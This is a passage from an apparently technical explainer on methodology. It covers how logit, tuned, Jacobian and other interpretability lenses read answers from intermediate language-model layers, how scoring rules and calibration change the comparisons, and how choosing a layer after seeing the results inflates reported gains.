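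An answer from SimLens at layer 18 may not have existed at layer 18, because the later layers still process the vector. However, those layers can't attend to the rest of the prompt. If the prompt contained false demonstrations, SimLens would prevent the late attention heads from attending to the false labels, much as Halawi and colleagues did by removing late attention. That would make SimLens a useful test of Halawi and colleagues' explanation, but Ma and colleagues used ordinary questions.

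### The Jacobian lens and Patchscopes

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which they developed mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It replaces the remaining layers with a matrix that approximates their average effect:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_L / ∂h_ℓ

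Each entry of J_ℓ measures how much one number in the last layer's vector changes when one number in layer ℓ's vector increases slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average these derivatives over a thousand passages. The average includes effects on later positions as well as the current one, so a high-ranking token is one that the vector tends to make the model produce now or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

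*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24.

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red", whereas the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word will come, then gives the most likely word of that kind. The tuned lens can therefore make a layer seem to have the right answer before the model has worked it out.

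Which lens performs best depends on the test. On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens found that step most reliably and the tuned lens least. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the final output, did so best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did so worst. The choice of lens can therefore change how accurate the intermediate layers appear. An experimenter who scored Gemma's layers 22 to 24 by whether "eight" ranked first would mark the Jacobian lens's readout of "spiders" wrong, although it is a sensible step towards the answer.

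The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies with the model and the measure. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for unstated intermediate facts in models that had given in to a wrong majority. At layers chosen in advance, the Jacobian lens placed the fact among the top 100 tokens far more often than the logit lens did in three of four models. Without the top-100 cutoff, the logit lens distinguished the fact from an unrelated one about as well as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly better in Gemma-4-E4B.

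The choice of lens can also change the result of an intervention. On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate step disturbed Claude's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. But *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) recovered correct answers from Minerva-7B by removing the direction of a false answer from its later layers, whether that direction came from the Jacobian lens or the plain unembedding.

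Patchscopes takes a vector from one run of a model, inserts it into a run on another prompt and has the model describe its content. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Patchscopes with the logit lens while models wrote out their reasoning, checking at each step whether the model had already settled on the correct answer. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes found the answer. The logit lens alone found it on 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer.

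Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is a conservative measure. The final-layer figure suggests another explanation, because a logit-lens readout at the last layer is the model's actual output and so can't be a misreading. Partway through its reasoning, a model may have an answer available while its next word is something else. Patchscopes can detect that answer, but the logit lens only shows what the model is about to write. The 25% disagreement is therefore not an error rate for the logit lens.

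### What a lens error can and cannot explain

A poor lens usually makes early layers look worse. If it scrambles the information in a vector, accuracy falls towards chance. Scrambling therefore can't explain why an intermediate layer beats a final output that is above chance, and a better lens should widen the gap. But if copying false labels has pushed the final output's accuracy below chance, even a lens that produced random labels would beat it.

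A constant preference for one label can also make an early layer look more accurate than it is. Suppose 70% of the film reviews in a dataset are positive and the logit lens at layer 10 always favours "good". That layer scores 70% without using anything in the review. A final output that depends on each review's content, but is wrong for 35% of them, scores only 65%. The tuned lens can have the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the first third of Claude's layers, its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

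Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy, which compares each label's probability with that label's median over the dataset. This cancels out a constant preference for "good", and layer 10 in the example drops to about 50%. Belrose and colleagues used the same score in their replication, so a constant preference is unlikely to explain either result.

In Ma and colleagues' tests on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.0% at full depth, 71.9% with the logit lens at layer 29 and 72.1% with SimLens at layer 18. Two different lenses give almost the same gain, so a misreading by the logit lens is probably not the cause. But the full-depth score is suspiciously low, since the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 83.7% after the same kind of fine-tuning. Llama's last layers may have turned correct answers into wrong ones or shifted every answer towards "yes" or towards "no", and accuracy alone can't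 show which happened.

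## How answer format and scoring rules move the comparison

If Llama-3.1-8B's last layers shifted every BoolQ answer towards "yes", they lowered its accuracy without losing any information about the questions, and a different scoring rule might show no drop. In general, an intermediate layer can score higher than the final output under one rule and lower under another, even when the vectors are the same.

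In the following invented example, a model labels six film reviews. The figures are the probability of "positive" when only "positive" and "negative" count.

| Review | Layer 20 | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Positive, 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Positive, 3 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Negative, 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Negative, 2 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Negative, 3 | 0.58 | 0.09 |

Suppose also that layer 20's top token in the whole vocabulary is always an ordinary word such as "the", while the final output always ranks one of the two labels first. Three common rules then give these scores:

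| Scoring rule | Layer 20 | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Top token in the whole vocabulary | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Likelier of the two labels | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Calibrated accuracy | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The final output does better than layer 20 under the first two rules and worse under the third. The first rule scores the answers a user would get by stopping the model at layer 20, while the third measures how well layer 20 separates good reviews from bad ones.

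### The whole vocabulary or only the options

In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) used the first two rules. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, with "A" and "B" as the possible answers, and applied the logit lens at every layer. Under full-vocabulary scoring, accuracy was near zero until about layer 22 of 32.

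The middle layers probably score low because the top token is rarely one of the answers, as with LLaMA-7B's 0% on BoolQ. Singh and colleagues note that in these layers it is often an ordinary word. Scoring only "A" and "B" would probably raise the middle layers to about 50% even if they contained no information about the article. Singh and colleagues tabulate results under both scoring rules only for the last layer, where the models do answer with letters and the two rules give nearly the same results. Their figures therefore can't show whether the middle layers favour the right letter.

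In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) scored only the option labels at every layer. They tested four models on 100 four-option questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. In most cases, accuracy stayed near 25% for much of the network and then jumped at one layer. For Qwen3-4B, the jump came at layer 25 of 36, and accuracy was 23–31% before it and 40–87% after it, depending on the dataset.

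Under options-only scoring, the final output beat the intermediate-layer readout after the jump in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The largest exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the intermediate readout scored 41% and the final output 32%. With 100 questions, that gap could easily be noise. After the researchers fine-tuned the model, the final output was nine points ahead.

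It isn't always clear which rule a study used. Singh and colleagues say their full-vocabulary rule matches the one in *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025). But Joshi and colleagues report accuracy near 25% on four-option questions in the first layers of phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Full-vocabulary scoring would give that result only if those layers already ranked answer letters first, which seems unlikely.

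Halawi and colleagues plotted several measures besides calibrated accuracy, including top-1 accuracy and the total probability on the task's labels. On these measures, the gap between true and false demonstrations appears as the model learns which labels the task uses. Before that point, a low top-1 score may only mean that the model hasn't yet identified the answer format.

### Calibrated accuracy

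In the film-review example, layer 20 assigns the higher probability to "positive" for all six reviews, so its raw accuracy is 50%. But the probability of "positive" is at least 0.81 for the three positive reviews and at most 0.74 for the three negative ones. Using the median, 0.775, as the threshold classifies all six correctly, so calibrated accuracy is 100%.

With more than two labels, Halawi and colleagues raise the threshold. For k labels, they count a question as correct if the right label's probability is above the (k − 1)/k quantile of that label's probabilities over the dataset. With three labels, the right label's probability must be in the top third of its values over the dataset. A layer with no information would still get about one in three questions right.

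This score does not correspond to an answer the model could give. Several labels can exceed their thresholds on the same question, but the score depends only on whether the correct one does. The thresholds depend on the other questions in the dataset, so you can't compute them from a single prompt. The method also assumes balanced labels. If 70 of 100 reviews were positive, a layer that ranked them perfectly would score only 80%, because 20 positive reviews would fall below the median.

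Calibration also has to apply to both the intermediate layer and the final output. Suppose layer 20 scores 68% with calibration and the final output scores 62% without it. If calibration would raise the final output to 74%, layer 20 trails by 6 points when both are calibrated.

Corrections of this size are realistic. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal cite earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who estimated a model's label bias by giving it a meaningless input such as "N/A". Correcting for this bias raised accuracy by up to 30 points, nearly three times GPT-J's average gain from stopping early with permuted labels.

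Halawi and colleagues calibrated the full model and the early layers in the same way, so their main result avoids this problem. In their uncalibrated results for GPT-J, accuracy was much noisier in the early layers and fell to the baseline in some of them, but it still peaked before the last layer on most datasets. Calibration therefore makes the effect in GPT-J easier to see but does not create it.

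Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report uncalibrated accuracy. A layer that always preferred "A" would score about 25% on their questions even if its probabilities contained much information about the right option. They conclude that a model "essentially selects its answer" where accuracy jumps, but earlier layers may already contain some of that information.

### Letters, first tokens and length

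A multiple-choice prompt might ask for Australia's capital and offer "A. Sydney" and "B. Canberra". To answer correctly, the model has to identify Canberra as the capital and link it to the letter B. If it has done only the first step by layer 18, that layer would look right when scored on the city names but would look like guessing when scored on the letters. Scoring by letters can therefore favour later layers even when the model has identified the correct city much earlier.

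The results from *The Hard Decision Layer* fit this explanation. For a given model, the jump in accuracy came at the same layer on nearly every dataset, and it stayed there when the researchers offered three or five options instead of four. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal think the later layers may specialise in choosing among the options. Replacing the letters with the numbers 1 to 4 made little difference, but accuracy rose more gradually with roman numerals. They suggest this may be because roman numerals are rarer as option labels in training data. They also note that their score gives no credit for "b" or "second" when the answer is B.

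When Halawi and colleagues used "A" and "B" as film-review labels, early layers did no better than chance. That result doesn't support the same reading, because the prompt never states which letter means "positive". The only evidence is in the demonstrations, which are false. The model may have classified the review correctly but had no way to determine which letter the experimenters would count as right.

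Longer answers raise another problem, because a lens reads one token at a time. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about images. For open-ended questions, they reduced the reference answer to its first content token and measured

margin at layer ℓ = (logit of the correct token) − (highest logit of any other token)

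A positive margin means the correct token ranks first in the whole vocabulary. This works well for "yes" and "no". But if the right answer is "New Delhi" and the model is about to write "New York", both may start with the same token, and the score would count the wrong answer as right. When a question had several accepted answers, Mann and colleagues took the highest margin among them, so different layers can get credit for different answers.

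Margins can also fall without any answer changing. In PaliGemma, an 18-layer model, the average margin on yes/no questions peaked at 10.85 at layer 14 and then partly declined. If the margin on a question falls from 10 to 6, the same token still ranks highest, even though the decline resembles overthinking on a graph.

Scoring the whole answer avoids the first-token problem but makes the score depend on the answer's length. Suppose a true answer has ten tokens with a log-probability of −2 each, and a false one has six tokens at −2.5 each. The totals are −20 and −15, so the false answer scores higher. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging over tokens, so the true answer scores higher, at −2 compared with −2.5.

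The choice between totals and averages affects early layers most. Sun's plots for Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed that totals in those layers mostly favor short answers. With averages, a layer that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary gives every answer the same score. Switching to averages would help such a layer on questions where the false answers are shorter than the true ones and hurt it where they are longer.

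### How a flatter distribution raises MC2

Another problem is that MC2, the share of probability a readout puts on TruthfulQA's true answers, depends on how confident the readout is as well as on how it ranks the answers.

Take a question with two true answers, whose log-probabilities are −20 and −22, and two false ones at −18 and −21. The true answers' share is

MC2 = (e⁻²⁰ + e⁻²²) / (e⁻²⁰ + e⁻²² + e⁻¹⁸ + e⁻²¹) = 12.8%

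Dividing all four log-probabilities by 4 gives −5 and −5.5 for the true answers and −4.5 and −5.25 for the false ones. The ranking doesn't change, so a false answer still comes first and MC1 stays at 0, but MC2 rises to 39.8%.

| Log-probabilities | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| multiplied by 2 | 0 | 1.8% |
| unchanged | 0 | 12.8% |
| divided by 2 | 0 | 29.1% |
| divided by 4 | 0 | 39.8% |
| divided by 100 | 0 | 49.6% |

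As a layer's probabilities for the four answers become more even, its MC2 score approaches 50%, because two of the answers are true. A less confident layer can therefore score 27 points higher than the final output without ranking any true answer higher.

Flattening lowers MC2 when the model is right. If the true and false labels in the example are swapped, dividing by 4 lowers MC2 from 87.2% to 60.2%. The two effects could cancel over a whole benchmark, but they may not on TruthfulQA, where many of the questions were selected because GPT-3 got them wrong. For a model with similar misconceptions, a flatter readout can raise the overall score more than it can lower it.

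Length normalisation can cause the same jump. If all four answers have four tokens, averaging the log-probabilities per token divides each total by 4. An experimenter who scored layer 20 with averages and the final output with totals would find a 27-point gap even if the two layers were identical.

Probabilities in real layers don't flatten as neatly as in the example. It is a better guide to later layers, where the readout already ranks the answers sensibly but with less confidence. In early layers, length dominates the totals, so MC2 mostly reflects whether the shortest answer is true.

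### Confidence and calibration error by layer

Studies of calibration error show how much confidence changes from layer to layer. In this context, "calibrated" has a different meaning from the one in "calibrated accuracy". A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter groups answers into bins by confidence and computes

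ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, while the other half have 60% confidence and 60% are right, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) at each layer of phi-2 on the humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off at layer 26. ECE rose from layer 25 to layer 28, then fell until layer 31. The last few layers changed the model's confidence considerably but left its accuracy about the same. Joshi and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream along which small changes improved calibration without reducing accuracy. A score that depends on confidence, such as MC2,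 could change over the last few layers even if no answer changed.

Singh and colleagues found the same late correction on news articles. On one dataset, LUN, LLaMA-3-8B finished with 86.9% accuracy and an ECE of only 0.016. They then tested it on articles that another model had rewritten, with fake news in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real news in the style of a tabloid. The most damaging rewrite lowered accuracy on LUN to 37.1%, but confidence stayed near 95% in the upper layers.

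The input is misleading here too, but the right answer doesn't appear in earlier layers and then disappear. Averaged over the rewrites, accuracy was at or below chance throughout the upper layers. However, the layerwise curves use full-vocabulary scoring, so they wouldn't show an earlier preference for the right letter if an ordinary word ranked above it.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested the calibration of eight model families on questions in many languages. Calibration was best at the last layer for English but somewhat earlier for most other languages, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. The pattern also held when they scored the full text of each option instead of its letter.

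Zhou and colleagues took the answer from the final output and measured the probability each layer assigned to it. Accuracy is therefore the same at every layer and only confidence can change, so their result doesn't mean that the earlier layers gave better answers.

AUROC helps separate better information from lower confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so rescaling every confidence by the same increasing function leaves it unchanged. The table shows the results for two models on a multilingual version of MMLU. Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using separate questions.

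| Model | ECE, final layer | ECE, best layer | AUROC, final layer | AUROC, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 22.4% | 14.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| Aya | 24.4% | 17.6% | 68.3% | 66.7% |

LLaMA3's earlier layer was better than its final layer at separating right answers from wrong ones, which flattening alone can't explain. Aya's earlier layer was slightly worse at this, and its lower ECE probably comes from correcting overconfidence. A standard method for rescaling confidence reduced the ECE of Aya's final layer to 9.2%, well below the ECE of its best intermediate layer.

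In an extreme case, LLaMA3 solved only 18% of maths problems in Bengali, and its expected calibration error (ECE), using one measure of confidence, was 66.0% at the last layer and 1.6% at layer 23. The lower ECE doesn't show that layer 23 can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because a layer that gave every answer a confidence of 18% would have an ECE of zero without being able to do so.

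*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (2025) found that confidence on English-language maths problems was most reliable in the last few layers of Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, measured by both ECE and AUROC. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' results for English multiple-choice questions. The advantage of earlier layers in Llama3 may therefore come from how its last layers handle other languages.

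Confidence curves can help distinguish a change in confidence from a change in the answer. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The two versions' confidence differed little at any layer when they chose the same option, but the difference spiked at an intermediate layer when they chose different options.

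*On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* applied the tuned lens to five models on 12 datasets and found that the final answer's probability developed across layers in much the same way whether the model was certain or uncertain. Within a single model, a curve of that probability may therefore be a poor way to identify the questions on which stopping early might help.

### A protocol that treats both readouts alike

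A fair comparison applies the same scoring code to the intermediate layer and the final output. It also has to show whether an advantage depends on the rule. The following steps would cover the problems above:

1. Fix the prompt, the accepted answers and the scoring rule before looking at any layer's results. If the options have letters, randomise which letter goes with which option.
2. For both readouts, report accuracy over the whole vocabulary and over the options alone, together with the total probability on the options. If that total is close to zero, options-only accuracy describes a preference that the model would not express if it stopped there.
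3. Report raw and calibrated accuracy for both. Compute each readout's thresholds from its own probabilities on a separate, balanced set of questions.
4. Where the options have letters, also score their full text. Give results for total and average log-probabilities, and don't rely on the first token if two possible answers share it.
5. Report MC1 next to MC2. Before computing MC2 or ECE, rescale each readout's confidence with a single constant fitted on separate questions.

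In the film-review example, step 3 would show that layer 20 has higher calibrated accuracy but lower raw accuracy than the final output. Layer 20 separates the reviews better, but stopping the model there and taking its preferred label would produce more wrong answers.

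## Choosing the best layer after seeing the results

Choosing the intermediate layer that scored highest makes its comparison with the final output uneven, even when an experimenter scores both by the same rule. In a 32-layer model, the best-layer gap compares the highest of 31 intermediate scores with the final output's single score, so it can be positive even if no intermediate layer is really better.

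### Why the highest score is too high

A layer's accuracy on a benchmark depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain. On a second set of similar questions, some layers would score a little higher and others a little lower. The layer that scores highest on the first set is often one that those questions happened to suit, so its score tends to fall on the second set.

Suppose all 31 intermediate layers have a true accuracy of 30%, meaning that each would get 30% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. An experimenter tests them on 817 questions, the size of TruthfulQA. The standard error of each layer's score is

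√(0.3 × 0.7 / 817) = 1.6 percentage points

If the layers' errors are independent, the highest of 31 scores is on average about 2.06 standard errors above the true value:

expected excess = 2.06 × 1.6 = 3.3 points

The best layer would therefore score about 33.3%. If the final output's true accuracy is also 30%, the experimenter would on average report a false gap of 3.3 points. With only 100 questions, the standard error is 4.58 points and the average false gap is about 9.4 points.

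Real layers are not independent. If layer 20 gets a question right, layer 21 usually does too, so an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores and doesn't help either layer win. Only the luck that layers don't share inflates the highest score. If the right-or-wrong marks of every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the excess becomes

expected excess = 2.06 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

The table applies this to the example.

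| Correlation ρ | Questions where one layer is right and the other wrong | Excess with 817 questions | Excess with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 3.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 0.5 | 21% | 2.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 0.8 | 8.4% | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |
| 0.9 | 4.2% | 1.0 point | 3.0 points |

This is a simplification, because neighbouring layers agree more often than distant ones. It also assumes that all the layers are equally accurate. If one layer had a true accuracy of 40% and the others 30%, that layer would score highest in almost every test of 817 questions, and its score would average about 40%.

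The comparison with the final output is also paired, since both readouts answer the same questions. At a correlation of 0.8, they differ in correctness on 8.4% of questions, and the standard error of the gap at a layer named in advance is

√(0.084 / 817) = 1.0 point

With separate questions for each readout, it would be 2.3 points. Pairing makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't remove the excess, because the final output's score is right on average and the best layer's score is still too high. A gap of 2.5 points would be strong evidence for a layer named in advance, but after a search through 31 layers it would be only 1 point more than selection alone produces.

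Picking the best of 30 to 50 independent layers would add roughly 3 points to Halawi and colleagues' averages under permuted labels. GPT-J's gain is far larger than that, but 3 points would be enough to explain the smaller gains of GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX if the researchers chose those models' layers after seeing the scores.

### The per-question oracle

The per-question oracle involves much more selection, because it uses the answer key to pick a layer for each question. Adding questions reduces the standard error, and so the excess in the best-layer gap, but it doesn't reduce how much the oracle overstates accuracy.

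Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an oracle in *RAEE* to argue that stopping a model early can correct its mistakes. When the final output of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer model, was wrong, at least one intermediate layer was right 90.66% of the time. They describe this as an analysis of SST-2, a film-review dataset, but call the figure an average, so it may include other tasks.

SST-2 has two labels, so a coin flip is right half the time. At least one of three independent flips would be right 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and at least one of four 93.75%. Three to four coin flips would therefore do as well as RoBERTa-large's 23 intermediate layers. Averaging over more tasks wouldn't change the comparison much. Even on TREC, a dataset in the same study with six question types, 13 random guesses would reach about the same figure.

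The oracle also leaves out cases where an intermediate layer would replace a right answer with a wrong one. On a two-label task, when a layer disagrees with the final output, exactly one of them is right. A practical system has to determine which one without seeing the correct answer.

If a system that chose a layer for each input corrected 90.66% of RoBERTa-large's mistakes on SST-2, accuracy would rise from 83.6% to about 98.5%. Huang and colleagues built such a system, called RAEE, which reached 84.6%, a gain of 1 point out of a possible 15 or so.

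### What RAEE's larger gains may come from

RAEE does much better with Llama-3-8B. The average score over eight tasks rises from 41.8 to 57.4. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, accuracy rises from 52.8% to 90.1%. On TREC it rises from 8.4%, about half the accuracy of guessing, to 51.8%. But on CR, a set of customer reviews, it falls from 72.9% to 58.0%.

To see where these gains could come from, it helps to know how RAEE chooses a layer:

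1. It runs the model on labelled training examples and reads an answer from every layer.
2. For each example, it stores the layers whose answer matches the label, along with their confidence.
3. Given a new input, it finds the 12 most similar training examples.
4. It adds up their stored confidences for each layer, ignoring values below 0.9 and giving more weight to closer examples.
5. It stops the model at the layer with the highest total and uses that layer's answer.

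This procedure could give the right answer even if no layer's output depended on the input. Suppose layer 3 outputs "subjective" for every sentence and layer 5 outputs "objective" for every sentence. RAEE would store layer 3 for the subjective training sentences and layer 5 for the objective ones. If a new sentence mostly resembled subjective ones, RAEE would stop at layer 3 and answer "subjective". The labels of the similar training sentences would determine the answer, although each layer on its own would score 50% on a balanced dataset.

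Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation, so it is only an inference, but several of their results fit it. The table compares Llama-3-8B with Gemma-7B on the five two-label tasks scored by accuracy.

| Task | Llama, final output | Gemma, final output | Llama with RAEE | Gemma with RAEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62.8% | 49.1% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| MR | 59.7% | 50.1% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
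| CR | 72.9% | 50.1% | 58.0% | 56.8% |
| MPQA | 51.8% | 50.0% | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| SUBJ | 52.8% | 48.1% | 90.1% | 90.2% |

The two models' final-output scores differ by up to 23 points, but with RAEE their scores are within 1.2 points of each other on every task except TREC, where Llama reaches 51.8% and Gemma 40.0%. The close scores on the other tasks are what you would expect if similar neighbours determined most of the answers in both models.

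Gemma also stops early on SUBJ, at layer 0.51 of 28 on average. It is hard to see how the model could have judged by then whether a sentence is subjective. RAEE would produce an average close to 0.5 if it sent sentences with one label to layer 0 and sentences with the other to layer 1, although other combinations could too. In an SST-2 example from Huang and colleagues, the 11 nearest reviews all have the same label as the new one.

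Huang and colleagues think the gains come instead from RAEE learning from training examples that the full model gets wrong but an intermediate layer gets right. When they removed those examples from the database, Llama's average fell from 57.4 to 44.4. But removing them could also remove much of the label information. If a model nearly always answers "positive", the examples it gets right are nearly all positive, so the neighbours can no longer be used to tell the two labels apart.

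Their explanation also predicts that the reduced database can't correct the full model's mistakes, but on SUBJ it raised Llama's accuracy from 52.8% to 81.7%.

A simple check would be to let the same 12 neighbours vote on the label without running the language model. If the vote did as well as RAEE, RAEE's accuracy would be no evidence that the intermediate layers contained the answers. Label leakage can't easily explain RAEE's gain in summarizing news articles, though. With a database built from Wikipedia text, RAEE raised Llama's score for word overlap with reference summaries from 8.95 to 14.01. But that score measures wording rather than truth, and the model ran about 30 of its 32 layers.

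### How large the bias is in practice

Some studies have measured how much a result changes when researchers choose the layer on separate data. The largest effect comes from models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, rather than on language. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) trained a simple classifier on each layer of six such models. They tested 36 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with randomly initialised copies of the models.

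For each combination, Jeon and colleagues compared the highest test score at any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on validation data. Choosing on validation data lowered the score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191, on scales from 0 to 1. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer beat the output when chosen on the test data but was more than 0.01 worse than the output when chosen on validation data. In 11, an intermediate layer still beat the output when chosen on validation data.

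Jeon and colleagues attribute even the largest of those 11 gaps, 0.202, to the model's architecture rather than to what it had learned, because the randomly initialised copy had much the same curve across layers. An intermediate layer can therefore have a real advantage that is little evidence of learned knowledge.

A reversal doesn't always mean the original gap was luck. For the model LuMamba on Alzheimer's disease data, the best layer on the test data was only 0.006 better than the output, while the layer chosen on validation data was 0.139 worse. Most of that difference probably came from choosing a layer that did well on the validation data but badly on the people in the test set.

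Two studies closer to language models found much smaller biases. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained truth probes on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, the probes' AUROC for telling hallucinated answers from factual ones averaged 0.952. Using nested cross-validation, which keeps the test data out of layer selection, they estimated the bias at no more than 0.010.

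*Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) tests a steering method, which changes a model's activations rather than reading an answer from them. The researchers added a vector at one layer of a model that processes images and text, and used 100 held-out examples to choose the layer. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was at most 0.3 points lower than if they had picked the best layers after seeing the results.

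A small bias can still matter when the effect is also small. In the case with the 0.3-point difference, steering improved the model by 0.9 points. Choosing the layers by their test results would have raised the reported gain by a third, to 1.2 points.

The amount of independent data probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The Alzheimer's test set has 159 five-second recordings, but they come from only four people. If a layer happens to suit one person's brain activity, it may do well on dozens of recordings at once. Lee and colleagues' datasets have between 4,135 and 20,000 examples.

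The effect of choosing a layer after seeing the results also depends on how scores vary across layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 17 to 21 all scored above 0.93 on Lee and colleagues' version of TruthfulQA. Choosing the wrong layer from such a group lowers the score only slightly, and chance probably affects the layers' scores in mostly the same way.

None of these three studies measured the bias for lens readouts. Researchers can't correct a logit-lens result by subtracting the studies' figures, because the bias depends on the number of questions, how often the layers disagree, and how close the layers' true accuracies are. An experimenter who has saved every layer's answers can measure the bias directly.

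### How to choose a layer fairly

The following procedure separates the search for a good layer from the test of whether it beats the final output.

1. **Name the layer in advance if possible.** It can come from an earlier study or a simple rule such as "use the middle layer". Lee and colleagues' middle-layer probes averaged 0.941, against 0.918 for the last layer and 0.952 for the best one. About two thirds of the best layer's advantage therefore remained without a search.

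2. **Otherwise, choose it on separate questions.** With 817 questions, an experimenter might use 200 to choose the layer and the other 617 to test it once. The last layer should be among the candidates. Any tuning of the readout should also be done for the final output. Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, first chose the best way of summarising the final layer's output. This improved the final layer's score in all 15 combinations of model and task, and switching to another layer then gave a further gain in 12.

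3. **If there are too few questions to set some aside, use cross-validation.** Split the questions into five parts. Choose the layer on four of them, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test set. The average gap estimates how well the whole selection procedure works, even if different rounds choose different layers. A logit lens needs no training, so one split per round is enough. A probe needs nested cross-validation, with a second set of splits inside the four parts, so that each layer is scored on examples its probe wasn't trained on.

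4. **Test the gap with paired data.** In a paired bootstrap, a program repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, keeps both readouts' marks for each question together, and recalculates the gap. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. If several examples come from the same person or are versions of the same question, they should be drawn as a group and kept in the same part during cross-validation.

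5. **If the layer has already been chosen on all the data, use a max-statistic permutation test.** For each question, subtract the final output's mark (1 or 0) from every layer's mark. Then reverse the signs of all these differences for a random half or so of the questions, using the same reversal for every layer. Calculate each layer's average difference and record the highest. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large the best-layer gap tends to be when no layer is better than the final output. If 1,200 of the repetitions match or exceed the observed gap, the p-value is about 0.12. Reversing whole questions preserves the correlation between layers. The test accounts for the search when asking whether any layer is better, but the observed gap is still too large as an estimate of how much better.

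6. **Try the chosen layer on a new dataset without searching again.** Fu and colleagues did this with two EEG models and five pairs of datasets. The layer chosen on the first dataset beat the final layer on the second in all ten comparisons. This is stronger evidence than a held-out part of the original dataset, which may share its quirks.

Every other setting that affects the result needs the same care. *BLADE* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used probes to decide when a language model could stop reasoning, and chose the probes' layers on validation data. It also kept 192 calibration questions separate from the 1,727 test questions. But for each benchmark, its main table reports the result from whichever of four stopping thresholds best balanced accuracy and speed, although the table's averages include all four.

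## Ordinary factual questions without misleading context

GPT-J's layer 16 lost its advantage over the final output when the demonstrations were true, so earlier layers may offer little improvement when nothing in the prompt is false. Asking a factual question with no demonstrations tests this more directly.

Accuracy might rise until the last layer, level off before it, or peak and then fall. An earlier layer is more accurate than the last one only if accuracy peaks and then falls. If accuracy levels off at layer 25 of 36, stopping there saves time but doesn't make the answers more accurate. In recent models, accuracy usually rises to the end or levels off, and clear falls are rare.

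### Multiple-choice questions

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal look for the layer at which a model's answer settles. They take the option letter the model gives as its final answer, use the logit lens to find its rank among the four letters at each layer, and average that rank over 100 questions. An average of 1 means that the layer's top-ranked letter always matches the final output, while a random order would give 2.5. The hard decision layer is the one at which the average improves most.

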